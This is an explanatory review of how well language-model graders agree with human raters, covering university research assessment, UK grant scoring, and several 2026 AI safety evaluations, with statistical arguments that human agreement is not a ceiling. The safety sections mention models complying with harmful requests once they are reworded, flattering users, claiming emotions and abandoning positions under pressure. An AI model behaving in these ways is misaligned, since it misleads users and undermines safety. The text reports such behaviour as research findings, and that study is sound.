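Universities do have ratings of individual articles, because they grade their own staff's work before deciding what to submit. *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues, 2026) used these ratings for 58 articles from Sheffield's Information School. Two colleagues had reviewed each article, and a senior team had then agreed a final rating on a four-level scale. Three models scored the articles in several formats, for a total of ten combinations of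 model and format. All the correlations with the school's ratings were positive, and all but one were statistically significant. ChatGPT's correlations were moderate, whether it read the full text or only the abstract, and Gemini's were weaker.

With 58 articles, the margins of error were too wide to tell which model or format was best. Individual scores could be far off despite the moderate correlation. For example, ChatGPT-4o, reading the full text, gave the same average score of 3.17 to one article the school rated at its lowest level and one it rated at its highest. The school's ratings are a better reference than the department average, but the data contained only the two reviewers' agreed ratings, not their original scores, so the study could not measure human agreement.

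### Why researchers use ranks and repeated scores

Nearly all of these studies rely on Spearman's rank correlation and pay little attention to exact agreement, because the models' scores cluster together and are usually high. When Langfeldt and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the articles as PDFs, it returned three stars in 95% of 1,740 attempts. ChatGPT-4o-mini's average score for environment statements was above 3.65 in every field, even though Kousha and colleagues had told it to act as a "very strict academic expert". Gemma was an exception on REF articles, averaging 2.66 across fields compared with the assessors' 3.10.

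When a model gives most articles the same grade, its exact agreement with assessors depends mostly on how common that grade is among theirs. In REF 2021, 47% of outputs earned three stars, so a model that gave every output three stars would match almost half of the grades without telling any two outputs apart. Rank correlation avoids this problem, and ranks suit a university that wants to choose its best articles. But a model with a high rank correlation could still award four stars to too many or too few articles. Anyone who needs actual grades has to convert the model's scores to the assessors' scale first.

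Bunching is also why researchers ask a model the same question many times. If a model gives most articles three stars, most of them tie, but repeating the question shows how close the model was to giving another score. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (Thelwall and Yang, 2025) compares an article that receives three stars 30 times with one that receives three stars 25 times and four stars five times. The second averages 3.17, which suggests that it may be slightly better.

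Thelwall and Yang also found a more direct way to get this information. For 96,800 articles, they extracted the probabilities that ChatGPT-4o-mini assigned to each possible score as it answered, and calculated a weighted average from them. This gave slightly higher correlations than the usual method. Asking the model to state the probabilities worked much worse, and more than half of its replies contained the same four percentages.

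Averaging repeated scores helps more when a model's scores vary more. In Thelwall and Mohammadi's study, averaging five scores raised the correlation in all 16 tests. In Thelwall's earlier test of Gemma, the gain was at most 2%, because the model gave the same score all five times for 95.7% of articles. A Gemini model did so for only 45% of articles, and its gain was 8%.

Averaging a model's repeated scores for an item reduces random variation but leaves any error that the model makes every time. People normally score an item once, so comparing a model's average of ten scores with one reviewer's score is reasonable only if users will run the model ten times in practice.

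### Grant applications, where both figures exist

In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) had several people's separate scores for the same documents, which the REF studies lack. UK Research and Innovation, the body that oversees government research funding, gave them 2,267 applications from four open calls in 2023. The Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC) ran two of the calls, and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) ran the other two.

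Academics with relevant expertise had scored each application from 1 to 6. Members of a funding panel had then given the shortlisted applications preliminary scores from 0 to 10 before meeting. Thelwall and colleagues tested six downloadable models inside a secure system with no internet access. Gemma 3 27B again performed best, when its scores were averaged over ten differently worded requests.

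| Rank correlation | Model with a reviewer | Reviewer with reviewer | Model with a panellist | Panellist with panellist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPSRC, first call | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.51 |
| ESRC, first call | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| ESRC, second call | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| EPSRC, second call | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| Mean of the four calls | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.38 |

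Gemma's scores had a correlation of 0.19 with those of individual reviewers, compared with 0.24 between reviewers. Reviewers agreed more with each other than with Gemma in all four calls, though only slightly more in one. Gemma's correlation with the mean of the reviewers' scores was higher, at 0.26, but comparing that with the 0.24 would repeat the mistake in ANVUR's comparison, because another human reviewer would also correlate better with the mean than with individual reviewers. These are raw correlations, not corrected for noise in the reviewers' scores.

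Thelwall and colleagues conclude that a model might replace one reviewer at the first stage. That is defensible if a funder will accept a slightly weaker reviewer, but both the model and the reviewers are weak guides. Thelwall and colleagues calculate that someone who used Gemma's scores to pick the better of two applications would agree with the reviewers' average 57% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

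The model did much worse against the panel. It correlated at 0.14 with individual panellists and 0.17 with their mean, while panellists correlated with each other at 0.38. But the panellists had seen the reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own, which would tend to make them agree more even if they judged the applications quite differently. Earlier research suggests that panel members also apply a scale more consistently than occasional reviewers do. These data cannot separate the two explanations, so 0.38 is not a measure of independent agreement. The model also had less information than the panellists because it did not see the reviews.

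The panel figures are also hard to compare with the reviewers' figures because panellists scored only the shortlist, where quality varied less, which tends to lower correlations. In the first ESRC call, where the panellists' scores were closest together, their agreement fell to 0.23 and the model's correlation with their scores fell to 0.08.

The model also received only two sections of each application, on the vision and the approach, although its instructions also covered judging the team, the budget, data management and ethics. Gemma 3 27B is a mid-sized model from March 2025, which the researchers chose partly because it could run in the secure system. A stronger model given the whole application might do better, and Thelwall and colleagues regard their correlations as conservative.

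Grant review also differs from the REF. Grant reviewers judge plans, including whether a team can carry them out, while REF assessors judge finished work and settle their grades within a panel. The reviewers' 0.24 is therefore not an estimate of how closely REF assessors agree.

Sandström and Thelwall (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, found a similar gap between models and human panels in a smaller Swedish study, which tested several models on 142 medical fellowship proposals from 1994. Two panels had scored 26 of the proposals, and the panels agreed with each other about twice as strongly as the models agreed with the average scores. Sandström and Thelwall point out that individual reviewers would probably have agreed less, because a panel's score already combines several opinions. On overall scores, the models correlated with each other at 0.34 on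 average but with the reviewers at only 0.22. The models therefore have some things in common that they don't share with the reviewers, so a second model's agreement is poor evidence that the first has graded as a person would.

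## How safety studies use human agreement to approve a model grader

Unlike researchers who study the REF, safety researchers usually have a figure for human agreement, because they recruit their own raters and can ask several people to label the same response. In five papers from 2026, researchers cited such figures to justify using a language model to grade other models' responses. They compared how well the grader agreed with people to how well people agreed with each other.

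### The argument for the agreement test

Researchers use model graders mainly because they need so many labels. In *Chain of Risk*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) gave about 41,000 prompts to each of 15 reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The team scored the reasoning and the final answer separately, each on 20 safety principles such as child safety and privacy. This produced 1.23 million texts and about 25 million scores. At one minute per text, one person would need 20,500 hours, or roughly ten years of full-time work, and few people could apply 20 principles in a minute.

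Researchers also have to repeat evaluations as new models appear. In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models for behaviour that could make users emotionally dependent on them, such as flattery or claiming to have feelings. Each model required 3,147 judgements. Four of the models came out in September 2026, four months after the first results, and the same grader could apply the same instructions to them. By then, human raters might have changed their standards or left the project.

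Few laboratories could pay several people to read every response, so the realistic alternative to a model grader is usually one person per response. If the grader agrees with people about as well as another person would, replacing that person should not reduce accuracy much. Laboratories can test this agreement without knowing the correct labels. The argument is strong, but it assumes that the grader's mistakes do no more damage than a person's. Different people make different mistakes, some of which cancel out over thousands of responses, while a single grader can repeat the same mistake throughout.

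Human agreement also shows how hard a task is. *Beyond Social Pressure* (Au and Noronha, 2026) tested whether models abandon a position when a user attacks it with philosophical arguments. Its grader reached a kappa of 0.51 with a human annotator, while two people who labelled some of the same responses reached only 0.40 with each other. One common convention calls agreement "substantial" only above 0.6, but rejecting the grader for falling short of that would hold it to a standard that people did not meet either.

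### How the five studies checked their graders

The two remaining studies cover more familiar safety questions. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) measured how often ten models comply with harmful requests once the wording no longer sounds alarming. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) collected 60,000 responses from ten models to prompts about subjects such as caste, religion and health in 12 South Asian languages.

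| Study | What people checked | Human raters | Grader with people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golchin and Wetter, safety | 100 responses | 3 | 90% (with the majority) | 82% |
| Golchin and Wetter, practicality | The same 100 | 3 | 94% (with the majority) | 77% |
| Li and colleagues, reasoning | Part of a sample of 80 texts | 3 | κ 0.71 | κ 0.62 |
| Li and colleagues, final answers | The rest of the 80 | 3 | κ 0.74 | κ 0.68 |
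| Huang and colleagues, first check | 90 responses | 6, in pairs | κ 0.71 | κ 0.76 |
| Huang and colleagues, second check | 180 responses | 6, in pairs | κ 0.65 | κ 0.73 |
| Pattnayak and Chowdhuri | 3,000 responses | 18 | κ 0.64 | κ 0.67 |
| Au and Noronha | 30 responses with two human labels | 2 | κ 0.41 to 0.47 | κ 0.40 |

The researchers drew similar conclusions from these results. Golchin and Wetter wrote that their grader agrees with the human consensus more than humans agree with each other, and Li and colleagues wrote that their graders agree with people at least as well as people agree with each other. Huang and colleagues described their grader as about as consistent with the annotators as the annotators were with each other. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri judged that their grader aligned well with human annotations. Au and Noronha also used the similar figures to explain their grader's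 errors, attributing them mainly to ambiguous labels rather than a systematic failure.

Studies often don't make clear who their human raters were. Golchin and Wetter call their three raters experts without giving their field, and Li and colleagues do not describe theirs. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri recruited bilingual speakers of English and at least one of the languages studied, which matters when judging a response depends on understanding a local insult or a political reference. Careless or poorly qualified raters will agree less with each other, which gives the grader a lower level of agreement to match.

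Pattnayak and Chowdhuri checked by far the largest sample, at 3,000 responses, but only a subset of unstated size received labels from more than one person. Their figure for agreement between people may therefore be much less certain than their figure for the grader. The annotators' figure of 0.67 appears alongside the unweighted results, so it is safer to compare it with the grader's 0.64 than with the grader's weighted kappa, which is also 0.67.

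### Matching a majority vote

In *Intent Laundering*, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 graded each response to a reworded request separately for safety and for practicality, meaning whether the details would work in the real world. Three experts then labelled 100 randomly chosen responses. Golchin and Wetter compared the grader with the experts' majority label, but compared each expert only with one other expert. ANVUR's comparison has the same mismatch.

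The published figures are enough to work out how often the experts themselves matched the majority. With three raters and two labels, either all three agree on a response or they split two to one. Let u be the share of responses on which all three agree. All three pairs of raters match on a unanimous response, but only one pair in three matches on a split response. Mean pairwise agreement is therefore

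A = u + (1 − u)/3

All three raters match the majority on a unanimous response, and two of the three match it on a split response. A rater's average agreement with the majority is therefore

M = u + 2(1 − u)/3

Pairwise agreement falls short of 100% by 2(1 − u)/3, and agreement with the majority falls short by (1 − u)/3, which is exactly half as much. It follows that

M = (1 + A)/2

This formula needs two labels, because with more than two, all three raters could choose differently and leave no majority. The experts' figures meet this condition, since Golchin and Wetter present them as results for binary evaluations. The shares are consistent with this, as 82% corresponds to exactly 73 unanimous responses out of 100, and 77.33% to exactly 66.

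The formula gives 91% for safety, so the grader, at 90%, does not outperform the experts. It gives 89% for practicality, below the grader's 94%. The one-point difference on safety means little because the 95% confidence interval for the grader's figure runs from 83% to 95%. The interval for practicality starts at 89%, so the grader's lead there is more convincing, though not certain.

This comparison still favours the experts slightly, because each expert's own vote helped to form the majority and the grader had no vote. Comparing the grader with individual experts avoids the problem. Golchin and Wetter don't report that comparison, but their figures give a range for it. Ten of the grader's safety labels differed from the majority's. The grader therefore matched an individual expert on safety between 81% of the time on average, if all ten were on unanimous responses, and 88%, if all ten were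 on split responses. The experts matched each other 82% of the time. For practicality, the same calculation gives between 83% and 87%, compared with 77% for the experts.

Responses that divide experts are probably harder for the grader too, so its true rate of agreement with experts on safety is likely well above 81%. The grader therefore seems to have agreed with an expert at least as well as another expert did. Golchin and Wetter's conclusion is reasonable, even though their comparison does not support it.

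It is less clear how well the grader separates safe from unsafe responses. Golchin and Wetter used percentage agreement instead of kappa because one label was much more common than the other, but this imbalance also makes high agreement easier to reach. On reworded requests from AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful prompts, the grader called 88% of first responses unsafe. If the majority of experts had also called 88% of the sample unsafe, a grader that labelled everything unsafe would have scored 88%, almost as high as GPT-5.1. Golchin and Wetter do not report the share that the experts called unsafe, so readers cannot tell how much better GPT-5.1 did than such a grader.

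To reduce ambiguity in borderline cases, Golchin and Wetter also merged a five-point safety scale into two labels and counted "moderately unsafe" as safe. If all three experts had called a response moderately unsafe and the grader had called it safe, the comparison would have recorded perfect agreement. Such a strict definition of "unsafe" is defensible in a study of successful attacks. But people disagree about where to draw the line between safe and unsafe, and a laboratory that also wants to catch moderately unsafe responses cannot rely on the 90% figure.

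### What small samples can establish

Au and Noronha measured human agreement on 30 responses. Two people judged whether a model had held its position or given way at least partly, and they agreed on 21 responses (70%). If the 30 were a simple random sample, the 95% Wilson interval for that agreement would run from 52% to 83%. The published figures imply that the two people would have agreed by chance on about 50% of responses. With that level held fixed, kappa could range from about 0.03 to 0.66. These limits are approximate because Au and Noronha balanced their sample across models and outcomes, and because the level of chance agreement is uncertain.

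A range this wide makes the human figure almost useless as a threshold. The grader's kappa was 0.51 over all 152 responses that a person checked. That is far better than human agreement if the true value is near the bottom of the range, and clearly worse if it is near the top. Comparing the grader and the people on the same 30 responses removes some of the uncertainty. But on a sample this small, one more matching response raises kappa by about 0.07, as much as the grader's largest lead over the human figure. Under the same assumptions, estimating human agreement to within 0.1 either way would take about 330 responses with two human labels each.

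In the first check by Huang and colleagues, three pairs of annotators each labelled 30 responses. The annotators agreed with each other slightly more than the grader agreed with them, with a kappa of 0.76 against 0.71, a difference of two responses out of 90. Kappa ranged from 0.63 to 0.93 across the pairs, and from 0.43 to 0.86 between the grader and individual annotators. In the second check, on 180 new responses, the grader's agreement was again slightly lower. Across both checks, annotators agreed with each other on 87% of responses and the grader agreed with an annotator 84% of the time, a gap that could still be due to chance.

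The grader is better judged on the responses that both people labeled the same way. When two people disagree, a grader choosing between the same two labels must agree with exactly one of them, so those responses cannot be used to tell a good grader from a bad one. Across the two checks, both people agreed on 236 responses, and the published totals imply that the grader contradicted them on 27 of these, or 11%. Ambiguity is a less likely explanation for these 27 disagreements, although both people can also be wrong.

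Li and colleagues' validation sample has 1,600 scores, many more than the other samples, but they come from only 80 texts, each scored on 20 principles. A rater who misreads a text may get several of its scores wrong at once, so the sample contains much less information than scores on 1,600 separate texts would. Many of the scores are probably also easy to agree on. For example, raters will usually all give a request about weapons the lowest score for copyright infringement. Easy matches like this raise exact agreement for both people and graders.

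Using only three human raters is another problem, because one unreliable rater affects two of the three human pairs. Suppose two careful raters agree with a kappa of 0.74, but each reaches only 0.56 with a careless third. The average human agreement is 0.62. A grader exactly as good as a careful rater would average 0.68, with a kappa of 0.74 with each careful rater and 0.56 with the careless one. It would appear to beat human agreement without being better than either careful rater. One careless rater could therefore produce a gap nearly as large as those Li and colleagues found, so researchers should check each pair separately before relying on the average.

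Li and colleagues' test may also understate how well their method works. They validated two graders, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, by averaging each one's agreement with each person. In the main study, they used the mean of the two scores, which should cancel some of the graders' separate errors. But they balanced the validation sample across kinds of safety failure, while most texts in the main study scored low for harm. The agreement they measured may therefore not hold across all 1.23 million texts.

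### When people receive the grader's instructions

In three of the studies, people worked from the same or nearly the same instructions as the grader. Li and colleagues gave the annotators and the grader the same 20 principles and scoring scale. In their second check, Huang and colleagues gave annotators the text of the grader's rubric, the written rules for deciding whether a response breaks a requirement. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri wrote annotation guidelines that mirrored their grader's prompt.

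It is sensible to give people and the grader the same instructions, because if their definitions differ, they will disagree even if both apply them correctly. But the test then measures only whether the grader applies the definitions as people do. If the rubric leaves out an important harm, both may miss it and still agree perfectly.

The rubrics in *EUDAIMONIA* may also suit one grader better than others. Huang and colleagues revised them until the verdicts of their main grader, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, matched their own reading of each requirement. In the second check, Claude's kappa with annotators was 0.65, compared with 0.59 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.44 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Claude may have scored highest because it is the better grader or because the wording suits it, and its agreement with the annotators is not enough to tell which.

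The violation rates depended heavily on the choice of grader. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the models under test, broke 28.5% of the requirements according to Claude Opus 4.6 and 41.2% according to GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 was the stricter grader for every model. But the order of the models barely changed, and the rank correlation between any two graders was at least 0.96. The study therefore supports its ranking of the models much better than it supports any one model's violation rate.

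Pattnayak and Chowdhuri's guidelines told annotators to err on the side of caution and label a response unsafe if it seemed "60/40 unsafe". The prompt for the grader, OpenAI's GPT-4o, had no such rule, so some of the disagreement may come from people having a lower threshold for "unsafe". The labels also overlapped. An appropriate refusal could count as safe, but a clear refusal had its own label, so a person and the grader could label the same refusal differently without disagreeing about whether it was harmful.

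### Which errors the graders made

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri also examined the errors in a separate sample of 400 responses. The grader had labelled 33 unsafe responses safe and 15 harmless ones unsafe, so it missed harm more than twice as often as it raised a false alarm. The kappa of 0.64 does not distinguish between these two kinds of error. If the same error rates held across all 60,000 responses, the true share of unsafe responses would be about 23%, not the reported 19%.

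The grader's agreement with people also varied by language, from a kappa of 0.57 in Nepali to 0.69 in Hindi. The study compares languages with each other, so uneven grading could be mistaken for a difference in the models' behaviour. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri give only one overall figure for agreement between people, 0.67, so readers cannot tell whether Nepali responses are harder for everyone to judge or GPT-4o understands Nepali less well.

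Huang and colleagues avoided this problem in their second check by measuring human agreement separately for each of nine requirements. On whether a response was too flattering, two people agreed 90% of the time, but Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with a person only 70% of the time, and the other two graders 65%. On whether a model had presented itself as having emotions, Claude agreed with people more often (92.5%) than people agreed with each other (85%). Each requirement had only 20 responses, so the exact gaps are uncertain. But flattery was among the most common failures in the study, and the grader's verdicts on it are some of the least reliable.

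Au and Noronha's detailed results cast doubt on the grader's most serious label. A score of 0 meant that a model held its position, 1 that it partly gave way and 2 that it gave way completely. The human annotator gave a 2 to 26 of the 152 responses. The grader agreed on only 10 of them, scoring 14 as partly giving way and 2 as holding position. Au and Noronha emphasise that 97% of the grader's scores were within one level of the annotator's, but that is easy to achieve on a three-level scale. Their main results combine scores of 1 and 2, and the grader was better at judging whether a model gave way at all, matching the annotator on 78% of responses. They also report how often each model gave way completely, but those rates depend on a label on which the grader and the annotator often disagreed.

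## The statistical case that human agreement is not a ceiling

A grader can usually agree with a person more often than two people agree with each other. Many researchers have instead treated agreement between people as the most that a machine can achieve, reasoning that if two people agree on only 82% of responses, a grader cannot agree with either of them more often than that. A laboratory that believes this will stop improving a grader once the grader matches people.

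### The claim and its counterexamples

Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, looked for the origin of the claim in natural language processing that agreement between human annotators limits how well a machine can perform. They quote six papers that make the claim, some by leading researchers, but none cited any evidence. Neither Boguslav and Cohen nor a professional literature search service could find a source that established it.

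The search service also looked for systems that had scored higher than human agreement. Among about 100 candidate papers, it found six describing 20 such systems. Their tasks included finding medical terms in clinical notes and detecting lies in recordings of trials. For these systems, the median human agreement was 0.75 and the median system score was 0.84.

Some of these counterexamples are weaker than they look. Researchers often measure people with kappa but measure a system with F1, which combines the share of its positive labels that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. The two statistics are equivalent only when chance agreement is close to zero. A system may also have an easier reference to match, as ANVUR's algorithm did. In one of the six papers, a judge settled the final labels, and a few systems also beat the annotators' agreement with that judge. Boguslav and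 Cohen rightly count those cases as stronger evidence.

A recent example with a model grader avoids both problems. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), two graduate students and GPT-4.1 rated the same 100 responses on a five-point scale. The students gave the same rating on 56% of the responses, while GPT-4.1 matched one student on 80% and the other on 62%. The difference between 62% and 56% is small enough to be due to chance, but the difference between 80% and 56% is not.

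The belief in a ceiling has also affected which data researchers collect. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, describe a team that built a new set of word-similarity ratings in 2015, partly because models had reached the level of human agreement on the existing sets. If human agreement was not the limit, researchers could still have used the old ratings to distinguish better models from worse ones.

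### What the simulations show

Richie and colleagues tested the claim with simulated raters, which let them control every cause of disagreement. In their first experiment, each item is a single number x, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A rater labels the item positive with probability 1 / (1 + e^−x), which is 50% when x is 0 and 88% when x is 2.

Two raters followed this rule independently. Both labelled the same 100 test items, and each labelled half of another 1,000. Richie and colleagues trained a simple statistical classifier on the 1,000 labels, compared its answers on the test items with each rater's, and repeated the procedure 100 times. On average, the classifier agreed with the raters at a kappa of about 0.35 (F1 0.67), while the raters agreed with each other at only 0.16 (F1 0.58).

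Suppose 70% of people would call a response unsafe. Two people chosen at random will agree about it 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), but a grader that always calls it unsafe will agree with a randomly chosen person 70% of the time. The classifier had similarly learned the more likely label for each item and gave it every time, whereas the raters sometimes gave the other one.

In the second, harder experiment, Richie and colleagues varied how far apart the raters' thresholds were, how consistently each rater applied their own rule, and how much of the raters' information the classifier lacked. They also tested a version of the classifier that answered partly at random. The classifier beat human agreement in 46 of the 54 combinations, including one they consider realistic, in which the raters agreed at a kappa of about 0.61, their thresholds differed slightly and the classifier lacked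 some information. Six of the eight failures came when the classifier lacked the most information, and seven came when it answered partly at random.

Raising the difference between the raters' thresholds increased the classifier's lead. The classifier learned a threshold between the two, so it was closer to each rater than they were to each other.

These results show that a grader can exceed human agreement, but not that any particular model grader does. The classifier learned from 1,000 labels by the same two raters, while a model grader usually has only written instructions.

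A grader can also outperform most human raters without being trained on human ratings. Uehara (2026), in *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling*, scored the fluency of 130 recordings of people learning English. The automated score combined measures of speed and pausing with a language model's judgement of the transcript, and Uehara did not fit it to any human ratings. About 80 trained raters had scored each recording. The automated score had a rank correlation of 0.82 with their mean, compared with 0.73 for the median rater, and did better than 81% of the raters. The average correlation between two raters was only 0.39.

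### Why an error-free grader agrees more than a second person does

The explanation comes from a simple model of measurement error that psychologists have used for more than a century. Suppose each rater's score X for an item is the sum of a value T, which all raters share, and an error E of the rater's own:

X = T + E

The errors average zero, vary equally for every rater, and are unrelated to T and to each other. Two raters' scores then have only T in common. The correlation between them, the single-rater reliability R1, equals the share of the variance in one rater's scores that comes from T:

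R1 = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E))

An error-free grader would return T. Its correlation with one rater is the standard deviation of T divided by the standard deviation of X, which is √R1. Since R1 is less than 1, √R1 is larger than R1, so the error-free grader agrees with a rater more than a second rater does.

Averaging the scores of k raters divides the error variance by k. The correlation between the means of two such panels, the panel reliability, is therefore

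Rk = k R1 / (1 + (k − 1) R1)

and an error-free grader correlates with one panel's mean at √Rk. This is the attainable correlation.

| Two raters with each other | Error-free grader with one rater | With the mean of 3 raters | With the mean of 10 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

The attainable correlation can be high even when raters barely agree. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), which uses people's ratings of how safe streets look, estimates a single-rater reliability of 0.14. It estimates an attainable correlation of 0.37 with one rating per image and 0.78 with the mean of ten ratings.

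Real graders make errors too. If a grader correlates at q with T, the value that raters share, and its errors are unrelated to the raters' errors, it will correlate with one rater at q√R1 and with a panel mean at q√Rk. Dividing the observed correlation by the attainable one (√R1 for one rater, √Rk for a panel mean) therefore corrects for the raters' noise and estimates q. A single rater's q is √R1.

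Researchers still confuse these quantities. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) treats the correlation between two panels as the highest correlation a noiseless model could have with a panel's mean. The correlation between panels is Rk, but the true limit is its square root, so if two panels correlate at 0.81, a model could reach 0.90. *SCRIBE* (2026), which also compares models with mean human ratings, takes the square root.

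### The UK grant figures, corrected for noise

The UK grant reviewers described earlier correlated with each other at 0.24. An error-free grader would therefore correlate at about 0.49 with one reviewer and 0.70 with the mean of three. Gemma 3 27B, the best of the models that Thelwall and colleagues tested, reached 0.19 with individual reviewers and 0.26 with their mean. Dividing either figure by the error-free grader's corresponding correlation gives an estimate of about 0.38 for the model's correlation with the reviewers' shared value, compared with 0.49 for one reviewer.

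The model, at 0.19, is less than two fifths of the way to the attainable 0.49. Treating the human level of 0.24 as the ceiling would make the model seem more than three quarters of the way to its limit. Most of the possible improvement lies above the human level, for this model and for any other.

The correction can also be applied to each call separately.

| Estimated correlation with the shared value | Model | One reviewer |
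|---|---|---|
| EPSRC, first call | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| ESRC, first call | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| ESRC, second call | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| EPSRC, second call | 0.36 | 0.55 |

Before correction, the model appeared to do better on engineering applications than on social science ones. Thelwall and colleagues suggested that this was partly because engineering reviewers agree more with each other, so their scores are a more consistent reference. The corrected figures support this explanation, since the model averages 0.38 for both funders. The model's performance is similar in all four calls, and the gap between it and the reviewers varies mainly because the level of agreement among reviewers varies.

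The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how well the proposal to replace one reviewer with a model would work. The mean of two reviewers' scores would correlate with the shared value at about 0.62. Adding a third reviewer would raise the correlation to 0.70. Adding the model instead, with equal weight, would raise it to 0.66, which is about half the improvement.

All these figures are approximate. The formulas are for Pearson correlations, while the study reports rank correlations. The 0.24 is an average over four calls, and each call's figures have a margin of error of several hundredths. Applications usually had two to six reviews, not always three. The second estimate of q would be 0.42 if the typical mean combined two reviews, and 0.35 if it combined four.

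Getting 0.38 twice suggests only that three reviewers is about the right number. It doesn't confirm that the errors are independent, because a model's correlation with a mean can be calculated from its correlations with the individual scores and the scores' correlations with each other, whatever caused those correlations.

### Estimating the limit from the ratings

The formula for Rk assumes that every item has the same number of ratings and that raters find every item equally hard. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, gives a method that needs neither assumption. For each item, one calculates the variance of its ratings and divides by the number of ratings, which estimates the noise in that item's mean. Averaging this over all items gives the noise variance, and subtracting it from the observed variance of the item means leaves an estimate of the true variance. The attainable correlation is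 then

√(estimated true variance / observed variance of the means)

Cumlin recommends at least 50 items with at least three ratings each. Huang and colleagues collected two labels per response in their safety evaluation, one fewer than the recommended minimum.

This limit can be checked because its square should equal the correlation between two similar panels. Cumlin randomly divided the raters in four datasets of speech, film and music ratings into two groups and compared the groups' mean scores. In three datasets, the estimate was within 0.01 of the observed correlation. In the fourth, the estimate was 0.26 and the observed correlation was 0.30.

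Knowing the limit helps explain a poor result. In Cumlin's example, the predictions of a speech-quality model correlated with listeners' ratings at 0.87, against a limit of 0.95. On recordings with bursts of distortion, the correlation fell to 0.39 and the limit to 0.70. The ratings were noisier there, but the model was also much further from the limit, so noise alone does not explain its poor performance.

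Pieper and Voran (2026), in *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements*, derive the same limit and note that it holds on average. A model can beat it by luck on a particular sample, but should not do so consistently on data it has not been trained on. They leave extending the limit to rank correlations for later work.

The limit can be very uncertain. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), an audit of model graders against workers' ratings, compared average ratings of 237 occupations between random halves of the raters. The two sets of averages correlated at only 0.05, which implies a limit of about 0.30 for the full set of ratings. But the interval for that correlation runs from 0.01 to 0.09, which puts the limit anywhere from 0.14 to 0.40. A grader that correlated with the ratings at 0.14 could therefore be close to perfect or far from it. The paper rightly describes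 its limit as dependent on assumptions and "not a universal ceiling".

### What 82% agreement allows

Safety evaluations often use labels instead of scores, and with labels the limit depends on how the disagreements arise. Suppose experts labeling responses "safe" or "unsafe" agree with each other on 82% of them, as in *Intent Laundering*.

One possibility is that each expert has a 90% chance of being right on every response and that their mistakes are independent. Two experts would then agree on 82% of responses (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A grader that was always right would agree with any one expert 90% of the time and with the majority of three experts 97% of the time.

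Another possibility is that 64% of the responses are clear enough that all experts agree, and that on the other 36% each expert in effect tosses a coin. Two experts again agree on 82%: the clear 64% and half of the rest. But no grader can be expected to agree with an expert more than 82% of the time, because nothing predicts a coin toss. In this case human agreement is a ceiling, and taking the majority of three experts does not raise it.

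Three labels per response cannot show whether the experts' disagreements are mostly even splits or mostly one person against many. Both patterns are consistent with all three experts agreeing on 73% of responses, the share in *Intent Laundering*. If the experts are interchangeable, the highest agreement a grader can expect to reach with one expert is between 82% and 90%. More labels per response would narrow this range by showing which pattern is more common.

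The coin-toss account comes from Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2009), *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*. In their model, people always agree on easy items and choose at random on hard ones, so kappa roughly equals the share of easy items when the labels are equally common. They had found that people who marked metaphors in texts sometimes reversed their own decisions weeks later. They recommend testing systems only on items where people agree, but warn that some of that agreement is luck. If two people agree on 900 of 1,000 items, up to 125 of those could be coin tosses that happened to match, at 95% confidence.

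Some evidence suggests that disagreement is concentrated in this way. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, took 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies and had three doctoral students and 13 language models label them under the same instructions. The models disagreed most on the texts that also divided the students, and recent models agreed with the students about as well as the students agreed with each other. If many of those texts divide people evenly, a model can't agree with people much more than people agree with each other. But clearer instructions increased agreement among people and between people and models, so the level of human agreement was not fixed.

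The grader's results in *Intent Laundering* suggest that, on at least some of the responses that divided the experts, one label was more likely than the other and the grader tended to choose it. If the majority label on every divided response had been a coin toss, the grader's expected agreement with the majority could not have exceeded 82% on safety and 77% on practicality. It reached 90% and 94%. The first result would happen by luck only about 2% of the time, and the second almost never.

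*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) uses agreement to compare people and models with a correct label that nobody has observed. Two people agree whenever both are right. If each is right with probability p, and one being right does not make the other less likely to be right, they agree with probability at least p². The average accuracy of a large group of annotators therefore cannot exceed the square root of their average agreement. For a small group, this limit is approximate. If annotators agree 82% of the time, their average accuracy is at most about 91%.

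Xu and colleagues derive a lower bound on the model's accuracy, which is its rate of agreement with the annotators' combined label. The bound holds if, when the combined label is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the right label as to repeat the mistake. A model whose lower bound is above the annotators' upper bound is more accurate than the average annotator.

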